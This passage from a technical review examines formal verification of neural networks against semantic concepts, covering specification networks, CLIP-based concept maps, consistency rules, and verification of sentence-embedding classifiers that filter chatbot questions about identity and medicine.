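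*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, by Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), argues that existing methods "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for systems with learned components, and proposes statistical guarantees instead. It measures a network's error as the total probability, in operation, of the inputs that the network gets wrong. For the bend detector, γ is the part of this total that comes from missed bends, so it depends on where and when the car drives as well as on the detector.

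Suppose a test set has 9,000 daytime images with 45 missed bends and 1,000 night images with 55, so γ is 1%. If the car then does half its driving at night, γ becomes the average of 0.5% and 5.5%, which is 3%, although the detector has not changed.

*Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a way to make this correction without labelling new images. The car records only how often each monitored activation falls into each of several ranges. A solver then removes as few images as possible from the labelled test set to make its activations nearly match the distribution recorded in the car, and the engineer recomputes the error rate on the remaining images. In the example, removing 8,000 daytime images at random would leave about 60 misses in 2,000, or 3%. The method assumes that the activations reflect whatever has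 changed. It also can't help with kinds of scene missing from the test set, because there are no labelled images of them to keep.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, used measured error rates instead of assuming perfect perception. They studied TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from camera images. For each true state of the aircraft, they counted how often the network gave each possible estimate on labelled images. They put these frequencies into a model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line during a whole run, which 1 − γ does not give.

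The calculation is exact for the model, so its accuracy depends on the measured frequencies. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues measured the two conditions separately. Within each condition, the model's errors are independent from one step to the next. If real errors come in runs, as missed bends probably do, the calculated probability could be too low.

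Other researchers have kept the proof and replaced the detector. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its concepts from a model trained on images and captions, and *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses separately trained networks. With these replacements, researchers don't always have to label images for each new concept, but the proof still depends on whether the replacement recognises the concept correctly.

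## Image classifiers checked against concepts defined by a second network

The road-bend detector read a late layer of the driving network, so it could only use information that the network had kept up to that layer. A separate network that takes the camera image directly doesn't have this limit. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed training such a network to recognise a single concept and using it inside the property that the verifier checks. For a car that has to brake at stop signs, the property is "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate", where f is the driving network, x is a camera image, and g is the specification network, a classifier trained only to recognise stop signs.

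The tool combines the equations of both networks with the negated property, in which g outputs yes and f does something other than brake. If a constraint solver shows that no input satisfies this combined formula, the rule holds for every image. The online version of the paper misprints this condition in Theorem 1, where f has the property if and only if the negated formula is "satisfiable". The surrounding text makes clear that the word should be "unsatisfiable".

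Xie and colleagues used the solver Marabou, which they had to extend because it accepted only one network per query. The common query language for verifiers had the same restriction, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). The language's new version, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), allows several networks in one query and gives access to their hidden layers. Engineers can therefore use a standard format to write properties that involve specification networks or probes.

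### 2,200 tasks and fifty proofs

Xie and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and on ten classes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographed road signs. They checked three properties:

- Class: if the specification network recognises class c, the classifier outputs c.
- Confidence: if the input resembles the training data and the classifier outputs c, its confidence exceeds a threshold.
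- Equivalence: two networks give the same outputs up to a small error.

The confidence property uses an autoencoder to check whether an input resembles the training data. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and rebuild images, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly.

Xie and colleagues used tiny networks to test whether the idea works at all, not how far it scales. For the class property, they shrank the road signs to 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three layers of 5. Each task had a 30-minute limit on a laptop processor. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) concludes that methods built on such solvers cannot handle large networks with high-dimensional inputs.

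Two datasets, ten classes, a range of thresholds and five rounds of training gave 2,200 tasks:

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 50 | Counterexamples, one time-out | All proved |
| Confidence | 1,000 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |
| Equivalence | 50 | All counterexamples | All counterexamples |

The many counterexamples are unsurprising, since nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties. The fifty proofs are harder to explain, but Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the road signs is responsible.

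Some linear algebra suggests that these proofs may be empty. As written, the class property covers every list of 256 numbers, not only pictures of signs. The specification network's first layer reduces the 256 numbers to 5 weighted sums, and the classifier's first layer reduces them to 12 others. Unless one of these 17 sums is a combination of the rest, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks, the 256 numbers can be chosen to give the sums any values. So if some 5 values make the specification network output yes and some 12 values make the classifier output a class other than c, an input with those sums exists and is a counterexample.

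The only exceptions are a specification network that never outputs yes and a classifier that always outputs c. In both cases the property holds trivially. A network with five neurons per layer, trained to pick out one kind of sign among many, could well have learned to answer no every time, which would make the proof trivial. The proof could be meaningful if the tool also kept every input within the normal range of brightness, but the written property has no such limit. The paper doesn't report the specification networks' accuracy. One more query, checking whether the specification network outputs yes for any input, would show whether that network is why the property holds.

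By the same argument, there should be a counterexample for the digits whenever the specification network recognises anything, and the solver found one in every task it finished.

The paper describes the confidence property as requiring that the network "classifies the input correctly with high confidence", but the formula contains no correct label. A classifier that confidently labels every 4 as a 9 would satisfy it. Including correctness in the formula would require the oracle.

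### What agreement between two networks guarantees

Suppose the engineer proves the stop-sign rule and checks that it isn't empty. She then knows that the car brakes whenever the specification network outputs yes, so the driving network can miss only stop signs that the specification network also misses. If the specification network misses 2% of stop signs, the driving network misses at most 2%, and the proof doesn't cover any of the signs that the specification network misses.

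The value of the proof therefore depends on how much the two networks' mistakes differ. Suppose the driving network fails to brake for signs half covered in snow. If the specification network was trained on snowy pictures, it recognises these signs, the proof fails, and the solver can return a snowy sign as a counterexample. If both networks were trained on the same summer photographs, both may miss the snowy signs. The proof can then succeed even though the car doesn't brake for them, because a sign that both networks miss doesn't count as a counterexample.

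Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data for this reason, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. This helps, but the two networks can still be wrong on some of the same inputs. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, as an oracle for ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier. The two models have different architectures and training data. CLIP classified 98.79% of the test images correctly, so if its errors were unrelated to ResNet18's, it should have been wrong on about 2 of the 163 images that ResNet18 misclassified, but it was wrong on 18. Some of these images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would make them hard for any pair of networks.

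Xie and colleagues also propose that regulators supply specification networks as references, or that certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV offer them as part of their testing services. A manufacturer could then no longer pick a detector that makes its own proof easy, and many people would be testing the same network. But all the certificates would share the reference network's blind spots. Manufacturers would also have a reason to train their own networks to imitate the reference, because this makes proofs easier, but it would copy the reference's mistakes into the cars. Keeping the reference secret would discourage imitation but stop outsiders from looking for errors. Either way, the regulator would have to measure how many real stop signs its network misses, and repeat the measurement when the signs or the roads change.

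### Concepts defined by captions

A specification network needs labelled images for every new concept. Mangal and colleagues avoided this by defining concepts in words and using CLIP to relate the words to images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both produce vectors of 512 numbers. Training makes a photograph's vector point in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector. To define "metallic", the researchers put the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaged the resulting text vectors. They measured the strength of the concept in an image as the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and this average.

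ResNet18, the network to be verified, has latents of 512 numbers, as CLIP does, but the two networks don't share directions. An affine map, r(z) = Mz + d, translates a ResNet18 latent z into CLIP's space, where M is a 512 by 512 matrix and d is a vector. M and d were fitted to bring r(z) as close as possible, on average over 21,000 training images, to CLIP's vector for the same image. On test images the map had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

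Each property compares two concepts. "Wheels > ears" means that r(z) has a larger cosine with "wheels" than with "ears". The images came from RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset in which people marked 18 attributes. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Each relevant attribute is expected to rank above each irrelevant one. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 orderings. The ten classes together give 522. A typical rule, "if the classifier predicts truck, then wheels > ears", is meant to check that the classifier predicts trucks for sensible reasons.

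### Checking the orderings with a linear program

As with the road-bend rule, the verifier can leave out the encoder and search a region of latents. Every remaining condition is linear:

- ResNet18's last part is a single linear layer, so "predicts truck" amounts to nine inequalities, one for each other class.
- The map r is affine.
- Both cosines divide by the length of r(z), so this length cancels when they are compared.

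Finding a counterexample is therefore a linear programming problem, which the solver solved within seconds. It also computed the largest violation, which is the most that "ears" can exceed "wheels" while the classifier still predicts truck.

With the same classifier and concepts, the rule can hold in one region and fail in another. Suppose there are two activations, the map leaves them unchanged, "wheels" points along z₁ and "ears" along z₂, and the classifier predicts truck when 2z₁ > z₂. If both activations can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the latent (0.6, 1) is a counterexample, because the prediction is truck but ears scores 0.4 higher than wheels. If z₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and z₂ between 0 and 0.5, wheels always scores higher and the rule holds.

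Mangal and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the region for each class. All of them build a box in latent space from the range of each activation over a set of images, as Cheng and colleagues had done:

| Images used to build the box | Outcome for trucks and cars |
|---|---|
| All images the classifier assigns to the class | Largest violations |
| Only those it assigns correctly | Smaller violations for every rule |
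| Groups that share a pattern of active neurons, one box each | Smaller still overall, with different rules failing in different boxes |

The last method produced 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. Only three of these 21 boxes had zero violation on all the rules, and each of the three contained a single valid input, because the smallest and largest values were equal for every activation. Proving a rule over such a box is the same as testing it on one image. Mangal and colleagues conclude from their results that proofs are possible for large models, but add that the properties hold only in small regions.

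As with the Audi network, such boxes contain many latents that no image produces, and Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations they found to these latents.

They also checked CLIP itself as a classifier, using boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations either side of each activation's mean. The solver found a counterexample to every rule at every size. The largest violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. The researchers intended these boxes to contain many real latents, but in 512 dimensions they probably contain very few, so a successful proof would have covered hardly any real images. A single activation outside its range puts a latent outside the box. If each activation follows a normal distribution, a latent has on average about 23 activations out of range for the largest box and about 411 for the smallest.

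A region of latent space can also replace the concept detector. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checks whether the controller predicts a right turn when the image indicates one, and writes that condition as bounds on the latent. Any image whose latent falls within those bounds therefore counts as indicating a right turn.

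Even a proved ordering would show only that latents classified as trucks lie closer to "wheels" than to "ears", not that the classifier relies on wheels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a stronger property, a smallest set of concepts that guarantees the prediction as long as those concepts stay unchanged. The number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of concepts. With 18 concepts, holding six fixed leaves 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of the others.

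### How much the concept map can bear

Mangal and colleagues write that their proofs are "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that the concept map assigns to words such as "wheels". If CLIP's direction for "wheels" responds to vehicles in general, a proof of "wheels > ears" shows that latents classified as trucks look more like vehicles than like ears, which is close to restating the prediction.

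They give three reasons to think the approach can still make progress. Models like CLIP keep growing and training on more data, so the concept map should improve. Engineers can validate the map statistically by measuring how often images of each class satisfy the expected orderings. They can also restrict verification to concepts that the model represents well. In the paper's validation, test images of trucks satisfied most of the orderings at high rates, except those involving "text". The researchers then tried to prove only orderings that held on more than 95% of training images. They call their assumptions strong, but argue that these assumptions make it possible to work on semantic properties of vision models at all.

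That is a fair defence of a research programme, but the validation is weaker than it looks because it uses only class labels. It checks whether trucks score higher on wheels than on ears, so a direction for "vehicle" would pass as easily as one for "wheels", which is again the problem of accuracy without alignment. RIVAL10's annotations would allow a harder test that compares trucks with visible wheels to trucks with hidden ones. Similar-looking concepts may be a particular weakness. In a 2025 position paper that preceded the stop-sign work by Dankworth and colleagues, Dankworth and Schwalbe warn that CLIP may be too imprecise to distinguish a circle from an octagon, as a rule about stop signs requires.

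Improving CLIP would also leave ResNet18's encoder unchanged. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 classified as a ship. CLIP correctly classified the photograph itself as a plane, but classified ResNet18's latent, translated by the map, as a ship. Because the classification and the concept strengths come from the same latent, both can be wrong while a rule connecting them still holds.

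To count how often this happens, Hu and colleagues gave CLIP the translated latents of the 145 images that ResNet18 misclassified and CLIP classified correctly. CLIP's classification became wrong in 61 cases, which suggests an error in the encoder, and stayed correct in the other 84, which suggests an error in ResNet18's last layer. When they attacked the images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, ResNet18 misclassified all of them, and the method attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder. A check on the relation between latent and output is therefore least likely to help against deliberate attacks.

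### What a failed proof can show

No certificate can establish on its own that a network recognises a concept. Even if two networks meant to recognise the same concept provably agree, both could be wrong. But if they give different answers for a picture, and the oracle has an answer for it, at least one of them is wrong. A counterexample can therefore refute the semantic claim that both networks recognise the concept.

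Somebody still has to find out which claim it refutes. For the stop-sign rule, a counterexample is an input for which the specification network outputs yes and the car doesn't brake. The engineer can show it to a person:

| What the person sees | What is at fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A stop sign the car should brake for | Driving network | Retrain it on such signs |
| A clear scene with no stop sign | Specification network | Correct the detector and measure its errors again |
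| Nothing recognisable | Region of inputs | Exclude such inputs and repeat the proof |

One picture of a clear scene without a stop sign is enough to refute the semantic claim made for the specification network on any set of images that includes that picture. An unrecognisable input can't serve as a counterexample, because the oracle gives no label to compare with the network's output.

To see whether they could get counterexamples that people can judge, Xie and colleagues checked the confidence property for digits with and without the condition that the autoencoder can rebuild the input. Without this condition, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to the original dataset. The two counterexamples they show from the check with the condition are much more meaningful. But the improvement depends on another learned concept, "looks like the training data", so the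 verifier leaves out an unusual but real image if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly.

Mangal and colleagues' counterexamples are latents, so there may be no picture to show anyone. The comparison that Hu and colleagues used, between CLIP's answer for an image and its answer for the translated latent, can partly replace a person's judgement when a real image exists. They tested this method by damaging ResNet18 in known places, setting the weights of a few neurons at random:

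| Damaged part | Errors attributed to encoder | Errors attributed to last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Last layer | 101 | 4,571 |
| One late block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method attributed most errors correctly in the first two tests, but in the third it attributed most of them to a layer that nobody had changed. An engineer can use it to decide where to look first, but shouldn't retrain part of a network based on its results alone.

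Searching close to real images is another way to get counterexamples that people can judge. Dankworth and colleagues start from a picture that the network handles correctly and look for a small change that breaks a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Linear probes on the network's hidden layers detect the concepts. In a counterexample, the probes must still detect both concepts while the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign". An ordinary attack only has to change the classifier's answer, so every counterexample is also a successful ordinary attack, but the reverse does not hold.

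The picture is then recognisable in most cases, but the change may have caused an error in a probe rather than in the classifier. Dankworth and Schwalbe expected probes to be the easier target because probes are imperfect to begin with. Dankworth and colleagues also allowed large changes, up to 0.3 per pixel. Within that limit, people had read some of Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits as different digits. A person should therefore judge the altered picture, not the original.

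Dankworth and colleagues used the counterexamples to retrain networks that had learned a shortcut. They had pasted a small coloured rectangle into the road-sign images, different for each class, so that a network could learn the rectangles and ignore the signs. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, on images that nobody had attacked:

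| Network | Before retraining | Retrained on ordinary attacks | Retrained on broken rules | Retrained on changes that favour the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on altered images of any kind. Using images that break the rules added at most 0.02, which for ResNet-8 is less than the variation between training runs. A test on a language model that classifies code as vulnerable or safe favoured the method more clearly. Retraining on ordinary attacks lowered the average F1 score from 0.569 to 0.423, while retraining on inputs that break the rules gave 0.587, though that gain over the original model is again within the variation between runs.

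The probes stayed fixed while the networks they read were retrained. Dankworth and Schwalbe had warned that retraining might accidentally destroy the concept outputs. A probe that detected octagons before retraining may detect something else afterwards, so an engineer who repeats the search has to validate the probes again before interpreting new counterexamples.

### Consistency between concepts as a test

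Concepts also constrain one another, which allows a check on new images without labels. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) tests pedestrian detectors against the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. The detector detects people, while small probes on its hidden layers detect eyes, arms and other body parts at each position in the image. If a probe detects an arm and the detector finds no person nearby, at least one of them is probably wrong.

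All these outputs are confidences between 0 and 1, so Schwalbe and colleagues used fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "implies" to such values. In one version, the truth of "a implies b" is the larger of 1 − a and b. If the arm probe gives 0.9 and the detector gives 0.2 for a person, the rule's truth value is the larger of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.2. A monitor that raises an alarm at low values would flag that position. They report that a single rule could uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. They also suggest using the scores to compare networks and to select unusual images for people to inspect.

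If the arm probe also misses the arm and gives 0.1, the truth value rises to 0.9 and the monitor raises no alarm. When the detector and the probes all miss a pedestrian completely, the rule is perfectly satisfied. An alarm is therefore evidence of an error, but a high consistency score is only weak evidence that the concepts are right. The rule also has exceptions, since a shop-window dummy has arms but is not a person. Dankworth and colleagues met the same difficulty when they measured the share of rules that a network satisfies. A rule whose condition is never met gets a perfect score, and networks that relied on a shortcut could score highly, so they did not use the measure as their main result.

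*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a consistency check for medical reports. A model takes a medical image and writes its findings, then its conclusions. Another component translates the findings into logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusions follow from them under a set of clinical rules, which a language model drafted and clinicians corrected. The method deliberately separates reasoning from perception, so if the model misses a fracture, lists no abnormal findings and concludes that the patient is healthy, the conclusion can pass the check.

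Schwalbe's (2022) dissertation on automotive vision, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, gives such checks a limited role in a safety argument. The dissertation distinguishes failures to generalise, failures of robustness, and faults in a network's internal logic. Consistency rules provide evidence about the internal logic. The engineer needs other evidence for the rest, including labelled images of pedestrians that her detector and its probes might both miss.

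## A text classifier verified over regions of sentence embeddings

In the earlier cases, researchers mostly had to assume that a verified region contained the inputs they cared about. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) measured how well this assumption holds for two classifiers of short texts.

Each classifier is meant to filter the messages a chatbot receives. The first recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which can be phrased in many ways, from "Are you a robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?". New laws forbid chatbots to mislead people about being artificial, so when the filter recognises such a question, a fixed reply can replace the language model's own. The second recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to decline.

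The robot questions come from R-U-A-Robot, a collection of 6,800 English sentences. The researchers counted its 680 ambiguous sentences as questions about identity, which gave 3,400 sentences in each class. The medical collection has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others.

Sentence-BERT, a transformer with 22 million parameters, turns each sentence into a vector called an embedding. The classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 units. An embedding is a latent, so this classifier is a probe. The verifier analyses only the probe, not Sentence-BERT. Both classifiers labelled roughly 94% of test sentences correctly.

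### The embedding gap

Most points in a region of sentence embeddings don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can invert the encoder to list the sentences that a region does contain. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

The gap matters because a certificate is most useful for sentences nobody has seen yet. The chatbot's developer can run the classifier on any sentence she already has, but she can't tell in advance which unseen sentences the certificate covers.

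A verified region may also contain sentences that belong to a different class. One robot question in the collection reads "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". Vicuna, an open chatbot, reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If both embeddings lie in a region where the classifier provably answers "robot question", the classifier is guaranteed to be wrong about the second sentence. The researchers call this an embedding error.

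### Cubes and fitted boxes

The simplest region is a cube around the embedding of one training sentence, in which each of the embedding's 30 numbers may change by up to a fixed amount. The cube's shape does not depend on which changes to the sentence preserve its meaning.

The alternative is to reword the sentence, embed the original and the rewordings, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. Simple rules produce typos ("Are you a robt?") and changes to words, such as repeating one or changing a verb's tense. Language models produce freer rewordings. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, the original sentence were at (0.50, 0.20), and two rewordings were at (0.52, 0.23) and (0.47, 0.21). The fitted box would run from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.20 to 0.23, an area of 0.0015. A cube of half-width 0.05, which is a square in two dimensions, also contains all three points, but its area is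 0.01. To make the boxes tighter, the researchers first rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

Even a tight box consists mostly of points unlike the sentences that define it. A sentence and six rewordings are seven points, so the smallest convex shape around them has at most six dimensions. The box around them has thirty dimensions and 2³⁰ (about a billion) corners. The convex shape would be a better region, but it takes too long to compute in thirty dimensions.

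The researchers also trained some classifiers on the boxes to make the regions easier to verify. During training, they searched each box for the point that the classifier handled worst and trained the classifier to answer correctly there.

### Small regions and large ones

They next generated a new set of rewordings of the training sentences, 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside the regions. The table combines these counts with the share of regions that ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, could prove for the ordinary classifiers:

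| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes of half-width 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes fitted to rewordings | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes have by far the best verification results, but they contain almost no new sentences. For the medical questions, 989 cubes contained 10 of the 11,209 rewordings. Someone who looked only at the share of regions proved would choose these cubes and get what Casadio and colleagues call "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless results". Cubes ten times as wide contain many more rewordings, but the verifier can prove hardly any of these wider cubes.

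Fitted boxes ease this trade-off. They contain at least as many rewordings as the wide cubes do. The verifier can also prove more of the boxes, because they leave out directions in which the rewordings don't vary.

A region's volume is a poor guide to how many sentences it contains. Together, the fitted boxes for robot questions fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box around the whole dataset, yet they contain nearly half of the rewordings. The single box around the class is 19 orders of magnitude larger than an average fitted box, but it contains only three percentage points more of the rewordings than all the fitted boxes together. Sentences occupy a tiny part of the embedding space, so a certificate for a large volume of that space may cover very few real inputs.

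A better verifier and better training each raised the share of fitted boxes that could be proved. Marabou, the complete solver, proved 12% of the boxes for robot questions and 62% of the boxes for medical questions. Training inside the boxes raised these figures to 45% and 82%, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the rewordings to the training data instead was much less effective, and for medical questions it lowered the share that Marabou could prove.

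The share of boxes proved depends as much on the verification tool as on the training. On the same medical classifier and the same boxes, CORA proved 29%, ERAN 57%, Marabou 82% and α,β-CROWN 88%. Marabou is complete, so it probably ran out of time on some of the boxes that α,β-CROWN proved. The share proved is therefore a lower limit on the share of boxes where the property is true.

The counts of rewordings include those in boxes that no tool verified, so fewer than 47.7% of the robot rewordings have a guarantee. The new rewordings are also variants of training sentences, and some result from the same kinds of change that the researchers used to fit the boxes, so the counts don't show how many questions from real users would fall inside.

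### Counting sentences with the wrong meaning

A second experiment looked for embedding errors. The researchers fitted boxes to typos, word changes and Vicuna's rewordings together, after discarding rewordings whose embeddings pointed in too different a direction from the original's. They then reworded sentences from the other class, such as questions unrelated to the chatbot's identity, and counted how many fell inside a proved box. These are some of the results with Marabou:

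| Classifier | Boxes proved | Rewordings of the right class inside | Proved boxes with an error | Rewordings of the other class inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary training | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1 | 27 of 40,270 |
| Robot, trained on boxes | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 | 101 of 40,270 |
| Robot, trained on boxes, larger encoder | 11.6% | 13.5% | 1 | 18 of 40,270 |
| Medical, ordinary training | 58.7% | 58.8% | 0 | 0 of 12,709 |
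| Medical, trained on boxes | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0 | 0 of 12,709 |

The last two columns show what this work adds to the earlier cases. One bridging assumption is that the concept does not change inside the region. Cheng and colleagues could only assume that their bend detector was right about every unseen image, but here the researchers sampled sentences and counted violations. A sample with no violations gives an upper limit on how common they are.

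For the medical questions, that limit is fairly low, at about 0.3%. When none of n independent samples shows an error, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 12,709 rewordings come from only about 1,050 different sentences, so it is safer to take n as 1,050. The limit applies to sentences like those in the collection. Someone who searches for a sentence with the wrong meaning inside a proved box may still find one.

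For the robot questions, Casadio and colleagues report errors in at most 0.09% of boxes, or 3 out of 3,400. But only about 744 of those boxes were proved, so the rate among proved boxes is 0.4%.

The third column is of limited use because the researchers apparently tested the boxes on the sentences they were built from. Its totals match those of the rewordings used to fit the boxes. Testing on the same sentences would also explain why the share of rewordings inside is nearly the same as the share of boxes proved. The first experiment used new rewordings, so it is better evidence that a box contains sentences it wasn't built from.

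The share of boxes proved can also rise because a classifier flags too many sentences. The researchers verified only boxes for the class they wanted to catch, so a classifier that always answered "robot question" would pass every time. Training on the boxes moved the classifiers somewhat toward this behavior. Based on the published precision and recall, the robot classifier went from missing 9% of robot questions to missing 1%, but from wrongly flagging about 4% of other sentences to about 17%. With the larger encoder, it wrongly flagged about 58% of them. A needless "I am a chatbot" does little harm, so a developer may accept many false alarms, but she should check how many there are before she draws conclusions from the share proved.

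For the same reason, embedding errors are fairly harmless in this filter. They would be dangerous in a filter that verified regions of safe requests, because a harmful request inside such a region would provably get through. The greater risk here is a robot question that falls outside every proved box, as nearly four in five of the known rewordings do. The classifier recognises most of those rewordings, but no proof guarantees that it will.

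### Who decides what a sentence means

The error counts cover only rewordings of sentences from the other class. A rewording of a robot question can also lose the question's meaning, as Vicuna's did in the earlier example. Because the box is fitted around the rewordings, it then contains a sentence with the wrong meaning, however good the encoder is.

This may happen often. Two people judged whether the label still fitted 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. One said it was wrong for 20% of them and the other for 24%. There were about four such rewordings per sentence. If the label is wrong for a fifth of the rewordings, and the errors are independent, then about 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the boxes contain at least one rewording that the label doesn't fit.

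The true figure for proved boxes may well be lower. Errors probably cluster on sentences that are hard to reword, and a rewording with a different meaning tends to widen its box, which makes a proof less likely. The filter on embeddings also removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings before the boxes were fitted. But the researchers could not tell whether it removed the right ones, and the number of boxes with errors was no lower with the filter than without it. So the true error rate could be many times the reported 0.09%. The problem is smaller for the medical questions, where one person judged the label wrong for 4% of Vicuna's rewordings and the other judged it wrong for none but was unsure about a quarter of them.

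The filter is also somewhat circular, because it uses the encoder to measure which sentences have similar meanings, and the experiment should partly test how well the encoder does this. With the smallest encoder, the filter kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions, and with the largest it kept 82%.

People are a better oracle, but they also disagreed. The two people's agreement about labels was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect, over the 290 rewordings they judged. Some of the embedding errors are similarly debatable. One proved box for robot questions contained "You a liar", a shortened form of "Are you a liar", and the collection labels the scrambled "are robot you you a" as not a robot question. Because an error count can't be more reliable than the labels it uses, an error rate well below the raters' disagreement means little.

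A developer can improve on these estimates by having people read a random sample of the sentences inside proved boxes. Three hundred sentences without an error would put the error rate below about 1%. She can do this because she starts from sentences, which people can read, rather than from points in the box. She still can't remove people from the process. Casadio and colleagues expect that nobody will ever define a perfect encoder, since it would have to provide the oracle-aligned distance, which is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

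### Regions drawn by a generative model

Images have an advantage over sentences here, because a generative model can turn points in a region back into pictures. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses such a model to define the region. The generator takes a picture and a few control settings and returns the same picture with, for example, more fog or blur. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and checks that the classifier's output stays the same for every setting within a limit.

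The proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but that set may not match the set of all foggy pictures. If the training data contained no thick fog, the certificate probably doesn't cover thick fog. A generator whose output didn't depend on its controls would return the same picture every time, and the proof would succeed without testing anything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They add that, as with the stop-sign rule, a counterexample can show which of the two networks is at fault.

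Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, keep the generator out of the proof. They attach a reversible layer to the classifier's internal features and train it with a decoder as a generative model. The verifier then needs to analyse only the inverse of that layer and the last part of the classifier. The decoder mainly serves to show counterexamples as pictures.

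Some of their regions are straight lines between the latents of two pictures, such as a face and its mirror image. For a classifier that predicts gender from faces, they verified 88 to 99 of 100 such lines, depending on the setup, in an average of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds each. Other regions vary a single control, such as rotation, and for many pictures they proved that the answer stayed the same over almost the control's whole range. But when every latent dimension could vary at once, they could verify fewer than 10% of cases at a radius of 0.01 and none at larger radii. The trade-off is the same as with sentences, since a line is easy to verify but has no width.

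They also rendered objects at intermediate angles, encoded the pictures, and measured how far the latents were from the line between the two extreme angles. The distances were mostly small, but a latent that is near the line and not on it is still outside the verified region. For rotation, at least, no person has to judge the pictures, because the rendering software records the true angle.

### Vehicle and the other embedding gap

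In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use "embedding gap" for a different problem, the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about a network to a proof about the program that uses it. Three of them also worked on the text classifiers.

Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide in a changing cross-wind. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The proof needs one fact about the steering network. Let x and y be the current and previous sensor readings, and c(x, y) the network's output. Whenever x and y are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, c(x, y) + 2x − y must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.

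The program rescales each reading from metres to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so 3.25 metres becomes about 0.906. Engineers usually write the property by hand three times, in rescaled numbers for the network verifier, in metres for the proof about the car, and in a third form for the training software. They then have to trust that the versions match. With Vehicle they write the property once, in metres, and a compiler produces the other versions.

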